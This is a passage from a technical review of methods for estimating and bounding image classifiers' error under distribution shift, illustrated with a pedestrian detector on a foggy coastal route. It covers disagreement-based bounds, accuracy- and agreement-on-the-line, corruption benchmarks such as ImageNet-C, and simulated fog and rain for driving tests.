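To fix this, they train another classifier to tell source from target, and multiply each target image's disagreement loss by its probability of coming from the target. Images that could come from either then count less, so training pushes the critic less to disagree on them. On 4,000 artificial data sets with two features, the original critic began to disagree with the classifier being evaluated on source data as the overlap between source and target grew, while the new critic kept agreeing.

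The new bound also assumes that images the classifier gets wrong in the region where source and target overlap make up no larger a share of all target images than of all source images. This assumption can fail when a difficult condition becomes more common.

On the coastal route, for example, both clear weather and light fog occur in the test set, so one could count the whole route as overlap. The assumption would then imply that the coastal error rate is at most 2.0%, and adding the sampling term would raise the bound to 5.0%. Reweighting gives 8.6%. The practical version is less extreme because it uses probabilities instead of a fixed region. A source-or-target classifier that responds only to fog gives light-fog images a weight of 0.875 and clear images 0.14, so most of the pressure to disagree in fog remains.

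Mishra and Liu repeated most of the earlier image tests and added a set of online comments. Without domain-adversarial training, their critic on logits reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the validity rate fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, below the 99% the bound is supposed to provide. They suspect the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. The failures were fairly small, averaging 2.9 points. With critics on features, the average gap fell from 28.4 to 25.4 points and the validity rate from 100% to 98.9%, a better tradeoff for an operator who needs a bound.

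Mishra and Liu's general version of the bound also includes Ben-David's joint error λ. In practice, they set λ to zero by assuming that the same labelling is correct in both domains.

### Training losses that miss the worst critic

Training cannot maximise the discrepancy directly, because a small change in a critic's weights usually changes no labels and so gives no direction for improvement. Researchers instead minimise a smooth loss that should lead to the same critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that earlier losses can lead to a different critic when there are more than two classes.

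Let w be an input's probability in the target divided by its probability in the source. Disagreeing on an input adds to dis(T) in proportion to the input's target probability and to dis(S) in proportion to its source probability. The worst possible critic therefore disagrees wherever w is above 1.

Rosenfeld and Garg's loss has a different switching point. On source images, it is −log q, where q is the probability that the critic gives to the classifier's label. On target images, it is

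log(1 + exp(s − s̄)),

where s is the critic's score for the classifier's label and s̄ is its average score for the other labels. The critic switches from agreeing to disagreeing when the scores of all K classes are equal. At that point, raising s slightly reduces the source loss at a rate of (K − 1)/K and increases the target loss at a rate of 1/2. These effects balance when w/2 = (K − 1)/K, so the critic disagrees only where

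w > 2(K − 1)/K.

The threshold is 1.33 with three classes and 1.8 with ten. So a critic for ten kinds of road user would agree with the classifier on inputs that are 1.5 times as common in the target, although the worst critic would disagree. With two classes, the threshold is exactly 1, so the problem does not affect the pedestrian classifier.

Marchant and colleagues replace the target loss with −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of the classifier's label. Their proof that this loss leads to the worst critic for any number of classes has a gap, because it assumes that the most probable label has a probability above one half. This need not be true with three or more classes.

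For example, with three classes and an input with w = 1.2, the combined loss is lowest when q is 1/(1 + 1.2), or 45%, however the critic divides the other 55%. If one label gets all of it, the critic disagrees with the classifier, as intended. If the other two labels get 27% each, the classifier's label still has the highest probability, so the critic agrees. Engineers can prevent this agreement by making the critic output the most probable other label whenever q is below 50%.

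The proofs concern unrestricted critics with unlimited data, so they don't establish which loss works better for linear critics on real images. Marchant and colleagues compared the losses on 130 combinations of shift and training method, and their loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. With domain-adversarial training, the number of invalid bounds fell from 13 to 6. For small values of α, both losses still produced invalid bounds more often than α allows.

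They also changed each pixel in some of the target images by at most 4 steps out of 255, to push the true error rate above the bound. The table gives two of the shifts for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Target images | Share altered | True error rate | Bound, original loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | none | 9.3% | 19.4% | 28.7% |
| New photographs | half | 35.7% | 20.2% | 28.5% |
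| Artificial frost | none | 16.9% | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| Artificial frost | half | 35.7% | 27.0% | 51.9% |

The new loss gave a valid bound for the altered frost images and the original loss did not, but the new loss's bound for the unaltered frost images was more than three times the true error rate. Both losses gave bounds that were too low for the altered new photographs. Each figure comes from a single run, and Marchant and colleagues warn against reading much into individual rows. Across all the shifts they tested, the new loss produced the fewest invalid bounds, though invalid bounds became more common with both losses as the share of altered images grew.

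Deliberate attacks of this kind are unlikely on a coast road, but they show that small changes can raise the error rate without much increasing the disagreement a linear critic can achieve. The assumption does not rule out natural changes with the same effect.

### What a weak critic does to the guarantee

A critic can be weak because its loss is unsuitable, its training stopped too early, or its inputs leave out what changed. In each case the measured discrepancy is too small, which lowers the bound and can make it fail more often than α allows.

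If the coastal error rate is 8.6%, the correct labelling has a discrepancy of 8.6 − 2.0 = 6.6 points, well below the critic's 18 points in the example. A badly trained critic might disagree on 1% of the test images and 3% of the coastal images, a discrepancy of only 2 points. The calculated bound would then be 2.0% + 2% + 3.0% = 7.0%, which is below the 8.6% error rate. More images would shrink the 3.0% sampling term and lower the calculated bound further.

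Rosenfeld and Garg weakened their critics by keeping fewer and fewer of the main directions in which the features vary. The bounds became tighter at first, then invalid for a large fraction of the shifts. Weaker critics also learned to agree with the classifier on source images more slowly and less evenly. Rosenfeld and Garg measured this with a score, which divides the highest agreement reached by the total up-and-down movement on the way there. A score near 1 means that agreement rose quickly and steadily. The score was roughly related to how far the bound lay above the true error rate, but they describe it as far from perfect.

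An operator can guard against a poorly trained critic by training many and keeping the one with the largest discrepancy on the held-out images. Mishra and Liu used 30 critics for each data set. Choosing the largest discrepancy can only raise the bound, so it can't make a valid bound invalid.

The operator can also test the procedure on a shift for which labels exist. In the invented test set, the error rate is 10.1 points higher in light fog than in clear weather. The operator can treat the clear images as the source and the light-fog images as an unlabelled target, then train a critic as usual. If the critic's discrepancy is clearly below 10.1 points, the procedure is too weak even for this known shift. The comparison should leave out the sampling term, which is 6 points with only 500 foggy images and could hide the failure. A critic that passes is strong enough for light fog, but dense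 fog may remove the features it used.

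## Extrapolating from test-set accuracy to new conditions

Another kind of evidence is how other classifiers' accuracy changed when researchers moved them from one test set to another. If it fell in a regular way, an operator could predict a new classifier's accuracy on the coast from its test score.

### Two test sets built again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how much accuracy fell under the smallest change in conditions they could arrange. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the steps used to make the originals. For CIFAR-10, they took new images from the same large collection of small web pictures, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals and paid online workers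 to pick out those that showed a named object. The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet set has 10,000.

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

| Test set and classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
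| CIFAR-10, ordinary deep network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, older method without deep learning | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell by 2.9 points, which nearly tripled its error rate, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

With 10,000 images, chance moves a score by about one point at most, so it can't explain the drops. Researchers had tuned their models on the original test sets for almost ten years, which could have made the old scores too high, but Recht and colleagues consider this an unlikely cause. If tuning had produced much of the recent progress, newer models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10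 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues can't rule out a loss from test-set reuse that affects all models equally.

Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder than the original ones. To test this for ImageNet, they built three versions of the new set from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images from each. The versions differ in the average share of workers who had picked each image as showing the object. When that share was 93%, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. At 85% it was 3 points lower, and at 73% it was 12 points lower. They used the 73% version for their main results because the original images averaged 71%.

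A new test set can match the old one on measured selection rates and still be harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure an image's selection rate exactly. Suppose seven out of ten workers pick an image. If the pool contains many more unclear images than clear ones, this image is probably an unclear one that scored high by chance.

An operator who collects labelled images on the coast makes similar choices. If annotators discard every image in which they can't tell whether there is a pedestrian, the measured error rate could fall by several percentage points without any change in the classifier.

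### A line through many models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same regularity under larger shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on source and target images, and plotted target accuracy against source accuracy. For many shifts, the points lie close to a straight line once the accuracies are rescaled.

The change of scale is necessary because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the CIFAR-10 percentages, for example, gives a negative accuracy for any model below 43%. The **probit transform**, Φ⁻¹, avoids this. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ⁻¹ turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2.05. The line is then

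Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Suppose that a group of labelled coastal images, tested with many models, gives a slope a of 0.9 and an intercept b of −0.6 (both invented). For the classifier with 98% accuracy on the test set, the calculation is:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.98) = 2.054.
2. 0.9 × 2.054 − 0.6 = 1.248.
3. Φ(1.248) = 89.4%.

The predicted error rate on the coast is 10.6%.

The fit can be very close, with an R² of at least 0.99 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets and for CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, and 0.98 for satellite images from later years. When Miller and colleagues varied model size, training length and the amount of training data, the models' accuracies changed but stayed on the line.

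Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a right answer is Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Eliminating s from the formulas for source and target leaves a straight line with

a = √(σ_S² + 1)/√(σ_T² + 1) and b = (μ_S − μ_T)/√(σ_T² + 1).

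If σ is 1 in the source, the invented line corresponds to coastal images that are 0.94 units harder on average and have a spread of 1.21. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this explanation is true. It assumes that a single skill determines how well a classifier does in both places, which is false if some classifiers are good in fog and others in clear weather.

Miller and colleagues derive a line from different assumptions. In their model, the images of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, and the shift moves these distributions closer together, spreads them out, and pushes them in a random direction. The random push hardly affects a linear classifier when there are many features, because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the classifier.

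### The labels behind the line

Fitting the slope and intercept requires labelled target images, which the operator lacks. A line fitted to another shift is a poor substitute. For a classifier with 98% source accuracy, the lines fitted to labelled CIFAR-10 data give error rates of 6.5% and 9.8% on two rebuilt test sets, 6.9% in artificial fog and 10.1% in artificial snow. In the invented example, changing the intercept to −0.4 lowers the predicted error rate from 10.6% to 7.4%, while changing it to −0.8 raises the rate to 14.7%.

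If the operator has labelled coastal images, running the classifier on them is simpler. The 500 labelled images in the invented example gave an error rate of 8.6% and a bound of about 11%. Testing 50 other models on the same 500 images adds little precision, because a sample that happens to be easy is easy for most of the models.

Labelled target data also show which models do better than the line predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines a model's **effective robustness** as its target accuracy minus the target accuracy the line predicts from its source accuracy. The invented classifier is right on 91.4% of the labelled coastal images and the line predicts 89.4%, so its effective robustness is 2.0 points.

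The model with the highest effective robustness may not be the safest choice, because effective robustness can rise while accuracy falls on both the source and target data. Suppose a change in training lowers the classifier's accuracy to 95% on the test set and 88% on the coast. The line gives 81.1% for a source accuracy of 95%, so effective robustness rises to 6.9 points. The paper therefore adds **relative robustness**, the change in target accuracy that the new training causes, which is −3.4 points here. None of the 204 ImageNet models tested in the paper had both large effective robustness and large relative robustness.

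### Fitting the line without labels

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated the slope and intercept from unlabelled images. They replaced each model's accuracy with the agreement between two models, the share of images to which both give the same label. Across more than 20 benchmarks and hundreds of networks, agreement followed a line when accuracy did, and only then, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

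Their simpler method, **ALine-S**, has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the test images and on the unlabelled target images.
2. Apply the probit transform to both figures and fit a line through all the pairs.
3. Use that line to convert the classifier's labelled test accuracy into a target accuracy.

Using disagreement as a direct estimate of error requires agreement and accuracy to be equal. This method requires only that they follow the same line, so the networks can differ in design and accuracy.

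**ALine-D** also uses how far each pair lies from the fitted line. For networks h and h′, write A for the average of their two probit-transformed accuracies and G for their probit-transformed agreement. Then

A_T = G_T + a(A_S − G_S).

Calculating the right-hand side requires no target labels. Each pair of networks gives one equation, and with at least three networks the equations determine an accuracy for each network. With more than three, there are more equations than unknowns, so the method finds the accuracies that fit best.

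Suppose that two retrained versions of the hypothetical classifier agree on 98% of the test images and 94% of the coastal ones, and that two weaker networks agree on 95% and 88.2%. The line through these points has a slope of 0.90 and an intercept of −0.30, which gives an error rate of about 6% for the classifier, compared with 8.6% from reweighting. The networks share more of their mistakes in fog than in clear weather, so their agreement falls less than their accuracy does.

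The published slopes and intercepts show an error in the same direction. The table applies both lines to a classifier with 98% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

| Target images | R² of agreement line | Error rate from accuracy line (needs labels) | Error rate from agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt set | 0.996 | 9.8% | 6.7% |
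| Artificial fog | 0.996 | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Artificial snow | 0.974 | 10.1% | 9.6% |

The agreement line gives the lower error rate in every case. It also does so for accurate models on rebuilt ImageNet and the satellite images, the other two shifts for which Baek and colleagues report a strong fit in their main comparison. The differences are mostly small, and only the difference in slope for CIFAR-10.2 was statistically significant. Still, an operator who needs a bound should not expect these errors to cancel out.

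ALine-D's estimates were good for most shifts with a strong fit, off by 0.3 to 2.1 points on average, though they were off by 3.9 for CIFAR-10.2. Thresholded confidence was often nearly as close, and was closer for rebuilt ImageNet (1.1 points against 2.1). On two harder shifts, tumour slides from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new cameras, ALine-D was off by 5.5 and 5.0 points, while thresholded confidence was off by about 12. Plain average confidence was off by 4.5 points on the wildlife photographs, slightly better than ALine-D.

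Baek and colleagues argue that the main advantage of their method is that an operator can check whether it applies. The R² of the agreement line was only 0.23 for the tumour slides and 0.42 for the wildlife photographs, and the method was indeed less reliable there. For CIFAR-10.2, however, the error rate estimated from the agreement line was about a third too low even though R² was 0.996.

The R² check also fails in the dense-fog variant. If every network gives the 500 grey images the same label, the estimated error rate falls to 5.4%, as it does with direct disagreement. The grey images add the same 10% of perfect agreement to every pair of networks, so the points stay almost exactly on a straight line and R² stays high regardless of what the fog hides.

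The method needs several networks, but they can be copies saved at different stages of one training run. Such copies gave estimates that were off by 2.2 points on rebuilt CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on rebuilt ImageNet. The models must be neural networks, because for older methods such as random forests, agreement often followed a line, but not the same line as accuracy.

### When the line breaks or reverses

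Miller and colleagues trained models on tumour slides. Among those with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Random noise can also weaken the linear relationship between test accuracy and accuracy in new conditions. When the researchers added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44. Noise with the same pattern of correlations as the images gave an R² of 0.93.

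Accuracy on the target can also fall as accuracy on the source rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks already trained on the tumour slides and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random starts and one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one. The differences in source accuracy were small, so they also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. These classifiers covered a wider range of accuracy and showed the downward trend clearly.

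They argue that earlier studies missed the trend by comparing too narrow a selection of models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the versions with ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart, the downward trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of points. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets.

One model can be more accurate than another on the test set but less accurate in new conditions if it relies on a cue whose relationship to the label changes. Suppose most pedestrians in the test images are near painted crossings, but on the coast people walk along the verge and the crossings are empty. A network that uses crossings to detect pedestrians scores higher on the test set than one that ignores them, but lower on the coast.

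*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of shift. In a **diversity shift**, the new inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover, but the same process produces the data. In a **correlation shift**, a misleading clue weakens or reverses. Extra fog is mainly a diversity shift, while the empty crossings are a correlation shift, so a good fit on fog is weak evidence about a town where people cross the road elsewhere.

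Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can help reverse the usual positive relation between source and target accuracy. They trained networks on satellite images in which the region gave a misleading clue to the label, and added label errors with a probability of 50%. Among the networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The two rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, when networks trained on wrong labels did not fit all of them.

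The useful features can't explain a wrong label, so a network has to memorise it with irrelevant ones. Sanyal and colleagues prove how much damage this can do to a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and outputs "pedestrian" if the score is positive. Suppose it uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. The new conditions leave the useful features alone but move the irrelevant ones against their weights by γ on average, with independent random variation of spread σ. Let C be the highest score of any pedestrian image in the source. The proof has three steps:

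1. The average movement lowers the score by at least kτγ, so the average new score is at most C − kτγ.
2. The random variation in the score has a spread of at most σM√k.
3. If kτγ is larger than C, the probability that random variation keeps the score positive is at most exp(−(kτγ − C)²/(2kσ²M²)).

The probability that the classifier now misses the pedestrian is therefore at least

1 − exp(−(kτγ − C)²/(2kσ²M²)).

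With τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = σ = 1 and C = 5, the miss rate is at least 19% when the model uses 60 irrelevant features and at least 96% when it uses 100. More training data can make this worse, because if the share of wrong labels stays the same, a larger training set has more of them to memorise. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets with wrong labels raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

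This is a lower limit on the error rate, so it can show that a classifier is dangerous but not that it is safe. Using it on a real network would also require knowing which features are irrelevant. The satellite experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but it had far more label errors than a careful driving data set should have, so it doesn't show that reversals are common.

Collapsed models, which give the same answer for every input, can make the linear relation between test-set accuracy and accuracy in new conditions look stronger than it is. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They turned each record into a sentence and used a language model to convert it into a list of numbers. Many of the models trained on these numbers collapsed. With one combination of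 method and language model, 62% of the models trained on California collapsed both there and in Puerto Rico. These models all fell on one point in the plot of accuracy in the two places, which raised R² although the remaining models followed no line. They also looked among the most accurate in Puerto Rico, because one class was much more common there.

The pedestrian example has the same weakness. If 10% of the images from each place show a pedestrian, every network that always outputs "no pedestrian" is 90% accurate in both places. Any two such networks agree on every image, so they would distort an agreement line too. The operator should remove networks that almost always give one answer before fitting either line. Switching to the F1 score in the census experiments still gave misleading correlations.

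### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Source and target accuracy follow a line on many benchmarks, but this may partly reflect which shifts the benchmark designers chose. If every misleading clue in a benchmark still predicts the label after the shift, a model that relies on those clues does well on both source and target data, and the two accuracies rise together.

The same methods can look fragile or robust depending on which groups of images an experiment includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) demonstrates this with coloured digits. Colour was strongly linked to the label in three groups of images, but the link was reversed in the third. Ordinary methods did well on the first two groups and badly on the third. The gap between typical and worst accuracy stayed large when another group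 with the usual link was added, but became much smaller when a second reversed group was added.

This could help explain a result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). On seven collections of images from several sources, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the methods designed for unfamiliar conditions. If misleading clues mostly kept working in those collections, removing them would have helped little. Another possible explanation is that the special methods failed to remove them.

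A benchmark for a car has to include the changes that the car could meet on its route. A close linear fit between test-set accuracy and accuracy in ten kinds of weather, all in one town, would not reveal that a model relies on a cue that works only in that town. A few labelled images from a second town might reveal it.

### Larger models

It is harder to tell which conditions are new to a large model, because developers train it on broad data before adapting it to a task. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of an unseen test domain doesn't address this first stage, so information about the test domain may leak into the model. A network that has already seen many foggy streets could be more accurate in fog than predicted by the line for networks trained only on clear streets.

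Such training does not always change the line. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, the networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without adaptation lost less accuracy on a rebuilt test set than the usual line implies, and two CLIP models were slightly above that line.

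Model size alone seems to matter less than source accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes, found that larger versions of DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, lost less accuracy than smaller ones. But the larger versions also had higher source accuracy, and after controlling for that, the correlation between size and target accuracy was slightly negative (−0.36).

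*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested agreement-based accuracy estimates on groups of large pretrained models adapted to a task. Estimates from one such method, ALine-D, were off by 2.0% of the true score on rebuilt CIFAR-10, 5.4% on distorted CIFAR-10 and 15.0% on distorted ImageNet. Estimates from thresholded confidence were off by 2.6%, 6.9% and 15.9%. The figures for distorted images exclude distortions for which agreement was only weakly correlated, so they apply only to the favourable cases.

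Results from recent vision-language models also cast doubt on a single scale of difficulty. *OODBench* (2026) compared the drops in these models' performance on unfamiliar images with the drops on images that were merely hard. Different samples of hard images gave almost the same pattern of drops, with correlations above 0.9, but the correlation between drops on hard and unfamiliar images was −0.65. If unfamiliar images were just harder ones, as in the model that Recht and colleagues propose, this correlation should have been positive. A model's score on difficult clear-weather images may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in fog.

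### Choosing a model and bounding its error

If the line rises, engineers can choose between models without knowing its slope or intercept, because the model with the higher test score will probably do better in the new conditions too. The choice is less reliable when the scores are nearly equal. Teney and colleagues warn that if the line slopes downward, choosing by test accuracy systematically discards the best models for the new conditions.

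Engineers could instead choose a model that did better in earlier conditions than its source accuracy predicted, but this only helps if the advantage carries over to new conditions. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) checks this for language models by correlating scores on two shifted test sets after removing the part that source accuracy explains. Otherwise, the scores could be correlated simply because good models tend to do well everywhere.

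Bounding one classifier's error rate is much more demanding than choosing the better of two classifiers. R² measures how close the models lie to the line relative to how widely their accuracies vary, so a group with widely varying accuracies can have a high R² even if individual models lie some way from the line. Suppose the transformed target accuracies in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5. With an R² of 0.99, a typical model is 0.05 from the line, and the approximate 95% upper limit on the invented classifier's error rate is 12.2%, compared with the predicted 10.6%. With an R² of 0.95, the limit is 14.4%.

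Both limits depend on the assumptions that the line is known exactly and that the classifier is a random member of the group. The second assumption is doubtful for a classifier with a new design or different training data. If the line is estimated from agreement instead of labels, the limits also omit the difference between that line and the one estimated from labels, which was 3.1 percentage points for CIFAR-10.2.

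## Stress testing with corrupted, simulated and searched-for inputs

The invented test set contains no dense fog, so the 19% bound for the dense-fog variant counts every dense-fog image as an error. Engineers may be able to lower the bound by making labelled dense-fog images themselves. If they add fog to a clear picture of a pedestrian, the original label still applies, even if the fog is too thick for an annotator to see anyone. They can then count errors as on any other test set, but they have to assume that the classifier is wrong about as often on artificial images as on real ones.

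### Corrupted photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard collection of artificially corrupted images. It contains ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen.

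Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, the 2012 network. If E(s, c) is a network's error rate on corruption c at strength s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, improved on AlexNet less on damaged photographs than on clean ones. It made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs (error rates of 23.9% and 43.5%), but its mCE was 76.7%.

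An mCE of 76.7% does not mean that the network is wrong on 76.7% of corrupted images. Even the plain error rates behind it are averages over a mix of corruptions that does not occur in real use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over corruptions in proportion to how often each occurs in the world, but the benchmark weights its 15 corruptions equally. Compression therefore counts as much as fog, which would be the wrong weighting for a camera on a foggy coast.

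A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, and the score is how often the classifier's prediction changes. Calculating the score doesn't require the correct labels, but a classifier that misses the same pedestrian in every frame gets a perfect score.

### Whether corruptions predict real conditions

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested whether networks that stay accurate on artificially corrupted images also stay accurate under natural shifts. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the clean test score predicts) on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. The correlation was −0.05 when deliberate attacks on the pixels replaced the corruptions. Some corruptions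 predicted robustness to natural shifts better than others, but none did so consistently.

For driving scenes, the results look better at first. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene. It compared their scores on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images with their scores on the real bad-weather images in ACDC.

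| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable way to compare models overall, though not for every condition. They did not adjust for clear-weather accuracy, and this omission could explain some of the difference between their 0.76 and the 0.24 for photographs.

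Even a perfect correlation would not give an error rate, since every network could lose 10 points of accuracy in artificial snow and 30 in real snow. The error rate on the coast also depends on fog, for which the correlation was weak. One possible reason is that the fog in this collection is a random cloud pattern laid over the picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

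A network trained on a huge collection of web images may do well on ImageNet-C only because its training images included similar corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found web images with the same kinds of noise, blur and weather as ImageNet-C. Training on such images weakens an ImageNet-C score as evidence about conditions that nobody has tested, but not as evidence about the error rate in fog, since the network will have had the same training when it is used on the road.

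Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Scores varied far more between models than they do on ImageNet-C, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. These distortions do not occur on roads, so there are no frequencies for weighting the scores, and the scores cannot be part of an error rate.

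### Making fog, night and rain

A more careful fog simulation uses the distance to each object. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, describe a program that adds fog to any clear street picture:

1. A neural network estimates the distance to the object in each pixel.
2. The user chooses a visibility, and the program calculates t, the fraction of light from each object that gets through, with the same optical model that Dai and colleagues use.
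3. The program mixes the clear pixel J with the colour A of the fog, giving the new pixel J·t + A(1 − t).

Errors in the first step's distance estimates affect how much of a pedestrian remains visible. On a standard set of street scenes, these estimates were off by about 15% on average. If visibility is 50 metres and the program places a pedestrian who is 50 metres away 15% too close, it lets through 7.8% of her light instead of 5%, which makes the artificial image easier than the real one.

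Taking the fog's colour from a clear sky gives it a blue tint, so Mohamed and Huang make it grey and keep its brightness within a range they derived from more than 2,000 photographs of real fog. For lidar, the program calculates the weakened echo from the object and the echo from the droplets, and keeps the stronger one. A distant car may therefore vanish, or a false point may appear close to the sensor.

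Engineers know exactly how thick simulated fog is, which is an advantage over recordings of real fog. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) found real fog hard to label, and real recordings usually lack visibility readings, so it added fog to existing street scenes at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 metres. Engineers can use such a series to find the visibility at which errors start to rise.

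Night is harder to produce from a daytime picture, because headlight glare, reflections and deep shadows depend on light sources that the picture does not show. Darkening the image adds none of these effects. Generative models can learn the look of night from real photographs, but they may erase a distant pedestrian or add one, and then the label carried over from the daytime picture is wrong.

Some test tracks instead spray real water on the sensors, but the actual rainfall can differ from the machine's setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at one German facility, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm of rain an hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm. An engineer who trusted the highest setting would overestimate the rainfall the sensor had been tested in by about 60%.

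The effect of artificial rain on lidar depends on drop size as well as the amount of water. In one earlier experiment, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain got heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm an hour, probably because a different set of nozzles changed the drops and the spray pattern. Xia and colleagues therefore measure rain along the line between sensor and target, and compare drop sizes and speeds with about 10,000 samples of real rain. The two paths they recommend scored only 0.43 and 0.46 for realism.

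### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

The difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart is the **reality gap**. It can produce false alarms, which are failures that do not occur on real roads and waste engineers' time. It can also produce false confidence, when the simulator is too easy and hides real failures, which makes a bound on the error rate too low. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies on driving systems and reports that 94% included some form of measurement or validation. Only 61 used more than one family of measures, such as both image similarity and driving behaviour, and even using several does not show which differences change a test's outcome.

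How real an artificial image looks is a poor guide to how useful it is for testing a detector. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's fog to an older method's in 93% of 440 comparisons, but that does not show that a detector would make as many errors in it as in real fog. The artificial snow looks unlike real snow to a person, yet it had the highest correlation in the comparison with ACDC. Automatic measures can also make the gap between real and simulated images look smaller than it is. According to *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025), ordinary image features group a real data set with its simulated copy because both contain the same scenes. The paper proposes measuring style separately from content.

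Comparing the component's outputs on matched real and simulated scenes is more relevant, but the outputs can agree for the wrong reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a steering network that produces the same steering angle for both scenes but uses lane markings in the real image and odd patches of sky in the simulated one.

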